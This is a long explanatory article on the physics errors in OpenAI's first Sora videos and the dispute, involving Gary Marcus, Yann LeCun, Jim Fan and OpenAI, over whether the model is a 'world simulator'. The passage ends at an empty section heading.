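# Physics failures in OpenAI's first Sora videos and the dispute over the "world simulator" claim

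## What OpenAI showed and claimed in February 2024

Sora is an OpenAI model that generates short videos from text descriptions. OpenAI previewed it on 15 February 2024 with clips of up to a minute and a technical report titled "Video generation models as world simulators". The clips looked far more realistic than those from earlier systems, but some showed impossible events, such as wolf pups appearing out of nowhere. Critics, above all the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, denied that such a system models the world or leads to one that does. OpenAI and its defenders replied that Sora's abilities were partial and would grow with scale.

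The public could not use Sora until almost ten months after the announcement. OpenAI's landing page, *Creating video from text*, shows 48 clips with their prompts, and captions five of the clips as examples of a weakness. It announced access for red teamers (outsiders who probe a system for ways to misuse it) and for some visual artists, designers and filmmakers. Two of Sora's researchers, Tim Brooks and Bill Peebles, said OpenAI was holding back a general release while it studied the risks. Their explanation appeared in a New York Times story that ran as the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *OpenAI unveils AI that instantly generates eye-popping videos* (2024). For comparison, the story described the blurry, distorted four-second videos that the startup Runway had shown ten months before Sora's announcement.

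### World models, physics engines and object permanence

"World model" had a fairly definite meaning before Sora. *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) described a three-part system for playing simple video games. One network compressed each frame of the game into a short list of numbers, *z*. A second network learned to predict the next list from the current one, its memory of what came before (*h*) and the player's action (*a*), expressed as the probability P(*z*ₜ₊₁ | *a*ₜ, *z*ₜ, *h*ₜ). These two networks made up the world model. The third part, a controller with 867 parameters in the car-racing game, used them to choose actions.

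Using only the compressed frames, the car wobbled and scored an average of 632 over 100 random tracks. Adding the predicting network's memory raised the average to 906, above the 900 at which the game counts as solved. Ha and Schmidhuber also trained a player entirely inside the model's imagined version of a game and then moved it to the real one. In this stricter sense, a world model lets a system predict what will happen, usually given what the system does. Looser uses of the term leave out the system's actions, and some require little more than an internal representation of its surroundings. OpenAI's technical report cited *World Models* in a list of earlier work on generating video, but adopted no definition of the term from that paper or any other source.

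A physics engine, by contrast, is software, familiar from video games, that keeps a list of objects and calculates their next state from rules. In *Invariant representations of mass in the human brain*, Schwettmann, Tenenbaum and Kanwisher (2019) describe its two core parts as a representation of a 3D scene containing objects with properties such as size and mass, and a model of the forces that act on them. They contrast it with pattern recognition, which works without such quantities. Jim Fan, a researcher at Nvidia, called Sora a physics engine, but OpenAI did not.

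Object permanence, a term from developmental psychology, is the fact that things continue to exist when nobody can see them. The term also refers to the understanding of that fact, which Jean Piaget first studied in infants. A video model with object permanence would show a dog walking behind a pillar and coming out the other side as the same dog.

### How Sora makes a video

OpenAI's technical report, *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024), describes the method only in outline. A first network compresses raw video in both space and time into a latent space, a much smaller array of numbers. Sora works entirely on this array rather than on pixels. The system then divides the array into spacetime patches, each covering a small region of the frame over a short stretch of time. These patches serve the same role as tokens, or fragments of words, in a language model. Because a still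 image is a video with one frame, the same scheme let OpenAI train on images and videos of any shape and length.

OpenAI then added random noise to the patches and trained a network to recover the clean ones, using a text caption as a guide. It trained a separate model to write detailed captions for every training video, and it uses GPT to expand a user's short prompt in the same style. The network is a transformer, the design behind large language models, which relates every patch to the others. Generating by removing noise is called diffusion, so the model is called a "diffusion transformer".

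OpenAI did not publish the exact training objective. A standard form serves as an illustration. Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2022), in *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models*, a paper that OpenAI cites, give it for images without a prompt; with the prompt added it reads:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x,c,\epsilon,t}\,\big\| f_\theta(x_t,\,t,\,c) - x \big\|^2, \qquad x_t = x + \sigma_t\,\epsilon$$

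Here *x* is the set of clean patches from a training clip, *c* is the clip's caption, *ε* is random noise, and *σₜ* is the amount of noise at time step *t*. The network *f* estimates the clean patches from the noisy patches, the time step and the caption. Training adjusts the network's parameters *θ* to minimize the average squared difference between the estimate and the clean patches.

No term in that formula represents an object, a mass or a force. If the network loses a chair leg, the wrong patches add as much to the sum as an equally large error in the colour of the sky. The network may still have learned something about chairs, because keeping track of objects may well be a good way to lower the error, and OpenAI's case is that something like this happened. But the objective rewards keeping track of objects only as far as it improves the patches.

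To make a new video, the software creates a grid of pure noise, whose dimensions set the clip's length and shape, and the network removes the noise over many steps. In the simplest procedure that Karras and colleagues discuss, each step moves the whole sample part of the way towards the network's current estimate of the clean result. If a step lowers the noise level by a tenth, the sample moves a tenth of the way, and the network then makes a new estimate. At the end, a decoder turns the clean patches into pixels.

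Sora denoises all the patches of a clip together, so it generates the last second at the same time as the first. A physics engine instead computes each state of a scene from the previous one. Sora can also extend a clip backwards, and OpenAI showed three videos made this way that have different openings but the same ending. Sora does not store a state of the scene and update it from frame to frame, so any regularity in how things move has to come from what the network learned about whole stretches of video.

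### The claims, from modest to sweeping

The most careful claim in the technical report is that Sora can "simulate some aspects of people, animals and environments" from the physical world. In OpenAI's examples, people and scenery shift consistently in three dimensions as the camera moves, a painter leaves strokes that stay on the canvas, and a man leaves bite marks in a burger. OpenAI said Sora could "sometimes" produce lasting changes like the strokes and bite marks. It also acknowledged that Sora did not model shattering glass accurately and that eating did not always change the food. The clips support the claim if "simulate" means producing footage that behaves as the real scene would.

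OpenAI wrote that these abilities arose without any built-in assumptions about 3D space or objects and were "purely phenomena of scale". The evidence for this claim is weaker. OpenAI compared samples from the same prompts and starting noise as training went on, and the videos looked markedly better with more computing power, but it published no measurement of whether objects persist more often or fall more correctly as the model grows. Outside experts agreed that size was the main factor. In Scientific American's *Everything to Know About OpenAI’s New Text-to-Video Generator, Sora*, the computer scientist Ruslan Salakhutdinov called Sora "a brute-force approach", and Jeong Joon Park found the algorithm almost identical to existing ones.

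From this, OpenAI forecast that scaling up video models is "a promising path" to general-purpose simulators of the physical world. Its wording grows more confident over the course of the report. In the opening summary, OpenAI writes that its results "suggest" this, and in the last paragraph it writes that it believes Sora's present abilities "demonstrate" it. In neither place does OpenAI give a test that would distinguish a world simulator from a very good video generator, or a model size or date at which the forecast could be judged wrong.

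OpenAI's Minecraft example falls awkwardly between its claims about what Sora could already do and its forecast. OpenAI wrote that Sora, when prompted with captions that mention the game, could "simultaneously control the player in Minecraft with a basic policy" while rendering the world around the player. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The network generates footage of a player moving about and the landscape responding, without running a copy of the game. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora is much more than a text-to-video generator* interpreted this to mean that Sora can create a Minecraft world and interact with it, much as in the original game, which goes beyond what OpenAI described. OpenAI listed text, images and video as inputs, but no way for a person to press a key partway through and see whether the world responds correctly, so "control" describes how the footage looks. Ha and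 Schmidhuber had offered this kind of interaction in 2018, in an online demonstration where visitors could override the driver's actions inside the race track their model generated.

OpenAI made stronger claims on the landing page than in the technical report. It wrote that the model "understands" what the user has asked for and also "how those things exist in the physical world". At the end of the page, it called Sora a foundation for later models that would understand and simulate the real world, an ability it expected to be "an important milestone for achieving AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. OpenAI expected the later models to reach that milestone, but its claim about understanding was about Sora as it was in February 2024. A few paragraphs below that claim, OpenAI conceded that Sora might not understand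 particular cases of cause and effect. For example, a cookie might show no mark after somebody bites it.

OpenAI made conflicting claims about object permanence in two documents published the same day. In the technical report, it wrote that Sora is "often, though not always" able to keep track of things over short and long stretches of a video, such as people, animals and objects that are hidden or leave the frame. On the landing page, it credited the model's "foresight of many frames at a time" and wrote that "we've solved a challenging problem of making sure a subject stays the same" when it goes out of view for a while. "Solved" could mean that OpenAI had found a method that works in principle, but someone who read only the landing page would not guess that the method sometimes fails. OpenAI was still using the sentence in December 2024, when it published the *Sora System Card* (2024)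 with the model's release.

OpenAI later softened its admissions about the model's flaws. It originally wrote on its landing page, *Sora*, that the current model "has weaknesses", but in a later copy it wrote that the model "still has room for improvement".

### What OpenAI kept back

OpenAI said that its technical report left out model and implementation details and that its evaluation was qualitative. The report did not give the model's size or the computing power behind it. *Generated Video Gets Real(er)* noted that the report also had no quantitative results or comparisons with earlier systems. It therefore did not show how often a hidden object came back unchanged, or in what share of clips something appeared from nowhere.

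OpenAI disclosed only that Sora's training data included publicly available and licensed videos. It declined to tell the New York Times how many videos there were or where they came from. A month later, Fortune (2024) reported that Mira Murati, then the company's chief technology officer, could not confirm whether the data included YouTube videos, saying, "I'm actually not sure about that." The December system card also gives no numbers, but it lists a broader range of sources: web crawls, standard research datasets, material from partners such as the stock-footage library Pond5, and datasets that OpenAI built in-house.

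OpenAI's silence about Sora's training data matters for the argument over physics. Several observers, including Salakhutdinov, suspected that OpenAI had trained Sora partly on footage from a game engine such as Unreal Engine, because the motion and camera angles looked too smooth. OpenAI has not confirmed this. If it is true, some of Sora's 3D consistency came from videos rendered by a program with explicit objects and geometry, and the claim of "purely phenomena of scale" would need qualifying. Scientific American also reported that the journalist Brian Merchant had found a Sora clip of a crested blue bird very similar to a video that was probably in the training set. Without the data, outsiders could not tell which clips showed a general grasp of how things move and which closely resembled training videos.

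Outside researchers also could not search inside Sora for signs that it represented mass or solidity, because OpenAI did not release the network. Schwettmann and colleagues did a similar search for mass in people. They scanned volunteers' brains while showing them objects splashing into water, sitting in front of a hairdryer or dropping onto a pillow, and trained a classifier on the responses to two of these scenes. The classifier could then tell heavy objects from light ones in the third scene about 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

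The remaining evidence was the clips, which OpenAI had chosen. Its landing page states that Sora generated every video there "without modification". That rules out editing but not selection, and Scientific American thought OpenAI had probably cherry-picked many of them. To address that suspicion, Sam Altman, the chief executive, invited strangers on social media to suggest prompts and posted the results, as Hetzner (2024) reported in *AI just took another huge step*. Those clips are somewhat stronger evidence because OpenAI cannot have prepared them in advance. But it still chose which requests to answer, and nobody outside the company knew how many attempts each video took. Months later, the Financial Times had executives write prompts for a trial that OODA Loop excerpted, but OpenAI ran the prompts itself and reworded some of them first.

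The critics were in the same position. In *Sora’s Surreal Physics*, Marcus worked from what he called the "small number of available" videos. A good clip in a hand-picked sample shows that Sora can produce such a clip, but not how often. Nobody could calculate a failure rate from either the successes or the failures. An error in a clip that OpenAI presented as a success is more informative, because the company had good reason to choose a cleaner clip if one was available.

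## The impossible events in the clips

### The failures OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI captioned five clips on its landing page "Weakness". The first came from a prompt for a "step-printing scene of a person running" (step printing repeats film frames to make movement look smeared and halting). Its caption says only that Sora "sometimes creates physically implausible motion". The Washington Post's *The future of AI video after Sora is impressive and flawed* (2024) points out that the man runs realistically on a treadmill but faces backwards. A real treadmill's belt, moving in its normal direction, would carry him off the end.

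The second prompt was for five gray wolf pups chasing each other around a remote gravel road. The pups merge and separate, so their number changes although none arrives or leaves. Marcus described them as winking in and out of existence. OpenAI admits in its caption that animals or people "can spontaneously appear, especially in scenes containing many entities", but does not mention that they can also disappear.

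The full third prompt was "Basketball through hoop then explodes", so the explosion was intended. OpenAI's caption refers to inaccurate physics and "unnatural object 'morphing'". According to BestHub's *OpenAI's Sora Video Model Is Hyped*, a ball appears from nowhere and clips through the hoop. "Clipping" is a video-game term for one solid object passing through another.

In the fourth clip, archaeologists dig a plastic chair out of the desert and dust it off. OpenAI says in the caption that Sora "fails to model the chair as a rigid object". The chair changes shape and, as Marcus noted, floats. Marcus was more struck by a man in a tan shirt who walks behind a man in a blue shirt and is gone after the camera pans around. OpenAI doesn't mention this in the caption.

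The last of the five clips shows a grandmother at a birthday table. In the prompt, she blows out the candles "with a gentle puff", but in the clip they stay lit. OpenAI's caption says that interactions between objects and several characters are "often challenging" for the model and sometimes produce "humorous generations", but it does not mention the candles.

OpenAI's text also described the unmarked cookie and the shattering glass, although none of the landing page's prompts mentions a cookie. A model that always kept the number of objects constant would show the wolf pups correctly but not the glass, which should become many pieces, and only at the moment it breaks.

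OpenAI later softened "has weaknesses" to "still has room for improvement" but left these admissions largely intact. The reworded page still has the cookie example and the five "Weakness" captions. OpenAI dated the earlier wording 15 February 2024, and a newsletter from the following days, The Peak's *OpenAI’s new video generator is scary good*, also used the word "weaknesses". OpenAI gave no date for the change.

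### Failures in clips without a warning

The clip at the top of OpenAI's page shows a woman walking down a neon-lit Tokyo street. Futurism (2024) pointed out that her left and right legs swap places at about 16 and 31 seconds, and suggested that OpenAI might not have noticed. Scientific American found that her necklace is missing in some shots, the fasteners on her lapels move and her jacket grows longer. Film crews can also make clothing mistakes between shots, and the clip cuts to a close-up about halfway through. But the first leg swap happens well before that cut, so a change of shot can't explain it.

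Another prompt asked for two pirate ships battling inside a cup of coffee. The camera moves until the rim of the cup is out of the frame, and then, as *Generated Video Gets Real(er)* noted, the rim emerges from the waves. A real rim would have stayed around the coffee. Jim Fan used the same clip as evidence in Sora's favour. TechFinitive's *What is Sora?* quotes him praising the foam around the hulls and the way the ships avoid each other, and concluding that the engine "still implements the correct physical rules". Fan was looking at the ships and the liquid, which stay in view, while the error involves the rim, which had left the frame.

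In a miniature-style view of a construction site, a vehicle drives over pipes that seem to have almost no height. A few seconds later, the pipes form a stack several feet high. Marcus credited this observation to Jurgen Gravestein. Either the vehicle drove through solid pipes or the pipes grew after it passed.

Marcus's complaint about the dalmatian is weaker. The prompt asked for a dog looking through a ground-floor window in Burano, Italy, and Marcus doubted that a real dog could make the leaps shown or get around the wooden shutter. He called this a mild case and said it might pass in a film. To settle it, someone would have to estimate distances and a dog's agility from the footage, which isn't necessary to see that a man can't vanish.

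Marcus also described a creature that flies backwards and has a boot where its wing should meet its body. He did not give the prompt, but the clip is probably one that Sam Altman posted in response to strangers' requests. According to TIME, one request was for a "half duck half dragon" carrying a hamster "dressed in adventure gear". The boot is consistent with the hamster's outfit. SlashGear's *The Coolest (And Creepiest) Video Demos From OpenAI's Sora* listed the result among the "truly weird" clips. The backwards flight is the clearer fault, because there is no real duck-dragon to compare the anatomy with.

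The Washington Post found errors in two more clips from the landing page. In one, a cat wakes its owner, and when it moves its left front paw, another limb appears in its place. In the other, the plumes of dust behind an SUV on a mountain road do not always line up with the rear wheels. Bill Peebles told the newspaper that early versions of Sora could not make a credible dog and had "legs coming out of places where there should not be legs". The cat's extra limb suggests that OpenAI had reduced this problem but not eliminated it.

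OpenAI also made clips to the Post's specifications. In a drone shot of a crowd celebrating the Indian spring festival of Holi, some people blur together and others are duplicated. In a black-and-white Hollywood scene, an actor is supposed to take a cigarette from a case and light it, but his hands do not perform the steps in any sensible order. PR Daily's *The Scoop* reported that he holds two cigarettes while the smoke comes from a third that has appeared in his mouth. The telephone on his desk has two handsets and a cord that turns into part of a lamp.

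### Five kinds of failure

Most of these errors fit into five groups. Some clips belong in more than one.

| What goes wrong | Disclosed by OpenAI | Found by others |
|---|---|---|
| Things appear or vanish | Wolf pups | Man in the tan shirt; cat's extra limb; cloned people at Holi; third cigarette |
| Rigid things change shape | Plastic chair; basketball | Construction pipes |
| Solid things pass through each other | None named in a caption | Basketball and hoop; perhaps the vehicle and pipes |
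| Causes lack their proper effects | Bitten cookie; shattering glass | Candles that stay lit |
| Motion is impossible or implausible | Runner | Floating chair; backwards flight; dalmatian's leap |

The Tokyo woman's legs do not fit well anywhere in the table. She has two legs throughout, and each keeps roughly the right shape, but the left leg becomes the right leg. The cup's rim is also hard to place, because a viewer cannot tell whether the old rim moved or a new one formed.

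The groups differ in how much a viewer has to remember to notice the error. The treadmill runner looks wrong in almost any short stretch of the clip. A viewer has to remember the man in the tan shirt and expect him to reappear to notice that he has vanished. The second kind of error bears most directly on object permanence, and a system can still make it even if it produces convincing short stretches of video.

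### How smooth footage can lose an object

OpenAI has not published a diagnosis of any of the clips, but Sora's method offers a plausible explanation. With the standard training objective given earlier, the network minimizes its error by estimating the average of all the clean clips that could lie behind the noisy one:

$$f^*(x_t,\,t,\,c) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,x \mid x_t,\,c\,]$$

The right-hand side is the expected clean clip *x*, given the noisy clip *xₜ* and the caption *c*. At the start, *xₜ* is so noisy that this average is a blur. For the wolf-pup prompt, it might be a grayish mass moving on a road that could turn out to be four, five or six pups. As the noise decreases, the blur has to sharpen into particular animals.

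The network sharpens the whole clip at once, using information from every patch. Patches close together in time provide strong clues about one another, because consecutive moments in real video usually look alike. A patch from three seconds earlier also carries information about how many pups there should be, but using it requires tracking which pup went behind which and which one should come out. If the network has learned that longer connection poorly, the clip can start with three pups and end with five. The footage in between then has to connect the two smoothly, and one way is for a new pup to peel away from another's side.

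For a few frames, a pup that appears from nowhere can look almost identical to one stepping out from behind its sibling. Only the earlier frames show whether the pup was already there. Similarly, the man in the tan shirt disappears behind his colleague normally, and the mistake becomes visible only when he fails to come out.

This kind of error has more chances to occur in crowded scenes, which fits OpenAI's caption about "many entities". Two pups form one pair that can cross, while five form ten. Suppose, for illustration, that each pair crosses once and each crossing has an independent 5 per cent chance of losing or adding an animal. A clip with two pups would then be free of these errors 95 per cent of the time, and a clip with five only about 60 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60).

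Continuity from moment to moment might also help explain the birthday candles. In ordinary footage, a burning candle is almost always still burning a fraction of a second later. A network that has learned this well, but has learned less about what a puff of breath does, would tend to leave the flames unchanged.

Denoising all the patches together should still make object permanence easier to achieve, because the network can adjust the beginning and end of a clip to fit each other. OpenAI credited this "foresight" on its landing page. But the method does not guarantee that the beginning and end will be consistent. A physics engine tracking five pups, by contrast, keeps all five until a rule removes one, even when they are out of view.

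### How much the clips can prove

Two of the critics' best examples came from clips that OpenAI had itself labelled as flawed. Marcus based his argument that Sora lacks object permanence on the clips of the vanishing man and the wolf pups, and his essay does not mention OpenAI's captions. The captions confirm that the errors are real and make it hard to accuse OpenAI of hiding the problem altogether. But OpenAI picked these clips because they were bad, so they are not evidence of what a typical Sora video looked like.

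OpenAI presumably picked the other clips because they were good, which creates the reverse problem. Critics still found fault with at least six of the 43 landing-page clips that had no warning: the Tokyo woman, the pirate ships, the construction site, the dalmatian, the cat and the SUV. That count depends on how closely people looked, and the dalmatian is a doubtful case. It also can't be used as Sora's failure rate, because it leaves out the videos that OpenAI discarded. Marcus put all the known footage at eight minutes.

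Altman posted so few clips on request that OpenAI could still "cherry pick the good ones", as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Sora What*. The two clips made for the Post are more useful to the critics because the newspaper chose the subjects and both clips contained obvious errors, even though OpenAI had every reason to send its best attempts. This suggests Sora regularly had trouble with crowds and careful work with the hands, but two examples are too few to show how often, and the newspaper may well have picked difficult scenes.

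OpenAI's admissions may be the best evidence of how often these failures occurred, because only the company had seen large numbers of Sora's videos. It wrote that Sora "sometimes" creates implausible motion, that complex interactions are "often" challenging, and that object permanence holds "often, though not always". These words are vague, but they describe recurring problems.

A single clip can refute a claim that something never happens. The clip of the vanishing man is on the same page as OpenAI's statement that it had "solved" the problem of subjects that go out of view. OpenAI could reply that "subject" means a video's main character, not someone in the background, but that claim would be much narrower than object permanence, which applies to everything in a scene.

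## What critics inferred and how defenders replied

### Does losing an object rule out a world model?

Gary Marcus treated the vanishing man as evidence about the inside of Sora, which he could see only from the outside. The main argument that Marcus made in *Sora's Surreal Physics* has two premises:

1. The most central part of a world model is a stable representation of the things that last in the world, along with the ability to reason about them.
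2. Sora's clips lose such things.

He concluded that Sora models how images change over time and does not model "what entities do in the world".

The conclusion also assumes that a system that represented lasting things would not lose them in this way. Marcus did not argue for that separately, and the strength of his argument depends on what he meant by "stable". If it means never losing anything, one vanished man is enough to show that Sora has no world model, but by that standard neither would a system that kept track of people in 99 clips out of 100. If it means fairly reliable, the argument needs a failure rate, which nobody outside OpenAI had.

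Marcus compared Sora with infants. Citing the psychologists Elizabeth Spelke and Renée Baillargeon, he wrote that children may be born with object permanence and have some command of it by four or five months, while Sora never really gets it despite "mountains and mountains of data". In a well-known experiment that Baillargeon, Spelke and Stanley Wasserman published in 1985, five-month-olds watched a screen swing back and forth like a drawbridge. The experimenters then placed a box behind it. The infants looked longer when the screen swung all the way over, through the space where the hidden box should have been, than when it stopped at the box. The psychologists inferred that the infants expected the box to still be there.

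This comparison supports Marcus less than it seems to, because the infants only had to watch, whereas Sora had to produce the whole scene. An infant who notices that a box is missing could not draw one. A closer equivalent would test whether impossible events are harder for a video model to predict than possible ones, as researchers later did with other systems. Infants also get a lot wrong about physics. *Mind Games* (Ullman, Spelke and colleagues, 2017) describes their knowledge of it as rich but "incomplete and inaccurate", and still counts it as knowledge.

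Marcus's second post, *No, Sora has not “learned physics”*, replied to David Friedberg, an investor and co-host of the All-In podcast, who had said that Sora "learned physics, on its own". Friedberg's claim went far beyond OpenAI's, which was about simulating "some aspects" of the world. Marcus answered that Sora is at best a semi-reliable guide to how the world looks, which is different from how it works. He argued that Sora is not a physics engine because it predicts images, and whenever physics and image prediction conflict, its output follows image prediction.

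Marcus's argument works well against Friedberg, since someone who had learned physics would not let a chair float. But his claim that image prediction wins is about the inside of a network he had not examined. His statement that Sora "knows only about pixels and image spaces" is also not quite accurate because, as OpenAI explained, Sora works on compressed video. This correction doesn't settle much, since compressed video can lack a list of objects just as pixels can.

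### Physics in the weights

Jim Fan called Sora a "data-driven physics engine". After some readers objected, he wrote in a second post, which Envisioning's *The Simulation Issue* (2024) reprinted, that Sora "learns a physics engine implicitly in the neural parameters" by training on huge amounts of footage. He did not think that Sora ran Unreal Engine or any similar program while generating video.

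Fan and Marcus agreed that Sora contains no hand-written list of objects. They disagreed about whether the network's learned weights served the same purpose. Fan pointed to ships that steer around each other and coffee that foams believably, while Marcus pointed to men who vanish. Both were guessing at the mechanism from its output, and a network that had learned physics only partially could produce all of these clips. Some of the caution was also lost as Fan's phrase spread. Gizmodo's *OpenAI’s Sora Is Coming for Your Video Games* said that Sora performs "thousands of calculations to predict how an object interacts with its environment", which OpenAI had not said.

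Nando de Freitas, then at Google DeepMind, defended Fan on social media with an argument that doesn't depend on any clip:

1. A network of finite size cannot store an answer for every situation.
2. It can therefore predict what will happen in any situation only by learning internal models that make such predictions possible, including intuitive laws of physics.

So he saw no reason to disagree with Fan. The first premise is hard to deny. Ten objects that can each be in any of 100 places have 10²⁰ possible arrangements, far more than the number of parameters in any network. To handle all of them correctly, a network would have to find some regularity.

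De Freitas's argument applies to a network that predicts well in "any situation". OpenAI admitted that Sora did not, so the argument doesn't show that Sora had learned internal models by February 2024. A network can also do well on ordinary footage by using simpler regularities, for example that people walking left usually keep walking left, but these regularities fail in less ordinary scenes. The argument does give a reason to expect better internal models from a network that predicts better across more kinds of scene, so it supports OpenAI's forecast better than Fan's description.

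Another defence came from Yishan Wong, a former chief executive of Reddit, who pointed out that people also mostly get by on "folk physics", as *Sora What* reported. People don't solve equations to catch a ball, for example. This is a fair answer to anyone who expects Sora to apply Newton's laws, but Marcus was asking for much less. He wanted Sora to keep track of a man who steps behind another man, which is a very basic part of folk physics.

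### Will more data cure the glitches?

Marcus also argued that the errors would last:

1. Most of the glitches show things that never happen in the training videos.
2. They must therefore come from a flaw in how the system reconstructs reality.
3. More data will not fix that flaw.

Marcus developed the point a day later in *Sora Can't Handle the Truth*, using a clip of a monkey playing chess in a park, which Altman had made for the YouTuber MrBeast. The board is seven by seven instead of eight by eight, and there are three kings, only one of them on the board. Marcus chose this example because the usual excuses don't apply. The rules of chess are well documented, the board stays the same throughout the clip, and the training data presumably held plenty of normal boards and few or none like this one. He thought the image was too sharp for a shortage of computing power to explain the errors.

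He argued that Sora gets nearly every small piece of an image right but has no grasp of the whole. Each square looks like part of a chessboard, but Sora does not track how many squares there are. Similarly, he wrote, "there is no database that says how many pups there are". He granted that Sora could generalize to some extent, since its training data probably included few monkeys at chessboards.

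Sora has no such database, but a transformer can draw on more than neighbouring patches. If a dog passes behind a pillar and comes out with the same spots, local continuity alone can't easily explain the match, because for a while the patches in between show only the pillar. The network has to use what the earlier patches contained. It may copy the dog's appearance across time without representing the dog as something that continues to exist, and Marcus could fairly say that copying falls short of what he asked for.

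The step from the second claim to the third is the weak one. An error that doesn't appear in the training data can still result from having too little data. A pupil who has seen only a dozen long divisions makes mistakes that no textbook contains, and practice removes many of them. Marcus had a stronger argument when he said that generative systems offer no way to encode and guarantee a rule such as "don't invent or eliminate objects". More training can make violations rarer but can't rule them out, which matters more for a robot's planner than for a music video.

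### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI does not appear to have answered Marcus by name, but Brooks and Peebles acknowledged Sora's limits in a talk at AGI House, a meeting place for AI developers. They called Sora "the GPT-1 of video", after the language model that OpenAI released in 2018. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora is the "GPT-1 of video" with plans to scale*, they said Sora still had to improve at complex physics, causality and consistency across space and time. They expected larger models to overcome these weaknesses, much as language models had come to write coherent text only as they grew.

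The two researchers and their colleague Aditya Ramesh took the same position on the No Priors podcast that April. The show notes for *OpenAI’s Sora team thinks we’ve only seen the "GPT-1 of video models"* (2024) give their view that AI video was still in its "GPT-1 era" and list a segment on Sora's limitations. The abstract for Brooks's talk at MIT that spring included OpenAI's claim about world simulators, word for word from the technical report.

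Altman gave the most direct response to the kind of argument Marcus was making. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*, he said that people see a model's weaknesses and conclude that "this is all fake", when in fact some of it works and some of it doesn't. He gave the example of a person who walks in front of an object, hides it for a few seconds and moves on, with the object still there afterwards. This example is as selective as that of the vanishing man, which shows the opposite, but it does count against Marcus's statement that Sora "absolutely fails" at object permanence.

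The comparison with GPT-1 is an analogy, and both sides could find support in the history of language models. OpenAI pointed to the great improvement in coherence with scale. Marcus replied that models much larger than GPT-2 still stated invented facts, and he considered Sora's glitches a visual form of this hallucination. Neither precedent shows whether physical errors would decrease with scale or persist. *Sora Can't Handle the Truth* used OpenAI's own comparison of samples made with different amounts of computing power, and Marcus concluded from it that more computing power adds detail.

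They also disagreed about how much data and computing power had gone into Sora. Marcus inferred from the quality of the images that OpenAI had used immense amounts of both. By contrast, the investor Nat Friedman, who had interviewed Sora's creators on stage, described their view in Marginal Revolution's *Nat Friedman discusses Sora, and image wisdom* (2024) as being that Sora was at "GPT-1 scale, not a lot of data, not a lot of compute". If they were right, such errors were to be expected from an early, small model, but if Marcus was right, the errors had persisted despite large scale. OpenAI withheld the only figures that could have helped settle the question.

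When OpenAI introduced Sora 2 in 2025, it again called the first Sora the "GPT-1 moment for video" and said that simple behaviours such as object permanence had emerged from scaling. Its leaders have differed on how such models relate to AGI. In a16z's *Sam Altman on Sora, Energy, and Building*, Altman bet that great world models would matter more to AGI than people think. The Decoder's *GPT reasoning models have "line of sight" to AGI* reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, later put models like Sora on "a different branch of the tech tree" and said the company was prioritising its text models.

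### LeCun's case against predicting pixels

Yann LeCun's objection would stand even if every clip were flawless. It concerns a system that has to act:

1. To choose an action, a system must predict what will follow from it.
2. Most of the visible detail in a scene is unpredictable, and most of it has no bearing on the choice.
3. A model that generates pixels must predict that detail anyway.

LeCun concluded that modelling the world for action by generating pixels is "wasteful and doomed to failure". He compared it to analysis by synthesis, a largely abandoned approach in which a system interprets an image by trying to generate a match for it. Landymore reported in *OpenAI’s Video-Generating AI Is “Doomed to Failure,” Says Meta’s Top AI Scientist* that LeCun did not object to generating pixels to make videos.

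His point can be illustrated with a driver who approaches a junction on a windy day and needs to know whether a lorry will stop. A video model must also predict how every leaf moves, and an error in the leaves can count against it more than an error in the lorry, because the leaves cover more of the frame. This is less of a problem for text. As The Decoder's *Meta's chief AI researcher says OpenAI's "world simulator" Sora is a dead end* summarizes the argument, a language model can give a probability to each of the finite number of symbols that might come next, but no such list exists for the next second of video.

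His alternative was the Video Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or V-JEPA, which Meta's *V-JEPA* (2024) announced on the same day as Sora. V-JEPA learns by filling in hidden parts of a video, but it predicts a description of those parts and never draws them. An encoder *E* turns the visible parts *x* into lists of numbers, or features. A predictor *P* receives these features and the positions *m* of the hidden parts, and estimates the features there. A second encoder, *Ē*, sees the complete clip *y* and supplies the target. In simplified form, training minimizes

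$$\big\| P(E(x),\,m) - \bar{E}(y)_m \big\|_1$$

where the subscript *m* selects the features at the hidden positions and the bars denote the total absolute difference.

Sora's training target is fixed, because it is the compressed video itself, whereas V-JEPA's target is a representation that the system learns. V-JEPA's encoder can therefore leave out details such as the flutter of a leaf, and training does not penalize the predictor for failing to guess them. The Meta researcher Quentin Garrido told Quanta Magazine (2025) that discarding unnecessary information lets the model "focus on more important aspects of the video".

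This freedom means the encoders could give every clip the same features, which would make the difference zero without the system learning anything. To guard against this, Meta's researchers made *Ē* a slowly changing average of past versions of *E* instead of adjusting it directly to reduce the difference.

Sora also compresses video, but its compressed form must keep enough detail for a decoder to restore a sharp picture. It therefore can't drop the leaves as V-JEPA can, so the compression doesn't answer LeCun's objection.

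The better reply is that LeCun overstated how badly generative models cope with uncertainty. A model that had to make a single forecast would blur all the possible futures together, whereas Sora starts from noise and produces one of them. *Sora What* remarked that LeCun had said only days earlier that nobody knew how to make such video, and that he then did not change his position. One reader quoted there suggested that robotics could use such models without planning in pixels, by generating situations a robot might meet and adding them to its real training data.

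The remaining charge, waste, concerns the computation needed for training. Meta reported that V-JEPA's freedom to discard unpredictable information made training 1.5 to 6 times more efficient. This supports "wasteful" but hardly "doomed", since a company with enough computers can do six times as much computation. The February 2024 version of V-JEPA did not plan anything either. It filled gaps in existing footage and took no account of actions, so it was some way from LeCun's own goal. It also produced no pictures that critics could check for visible errors, such as the extra wolf pups in Sora's video.

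Jianqiu Zhang's *What is Lacking in Sora and V-JEPA's World Models?* (2024) draws on Kant to argue that a coherent world model needs representations of separate objects, a law of change across space and time that comes before experience, and basic categories. Zhang argues that Sora lacks the law and the categories and that scaling up its training cannot supply them, while V-JEPA learns part of the law but does not fully capture the categories. The objection to scaling holds only if a network cannot learn such structure from data, and de Freitas said that a network would have to learn it that way.

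### Two senses of "world simulator"

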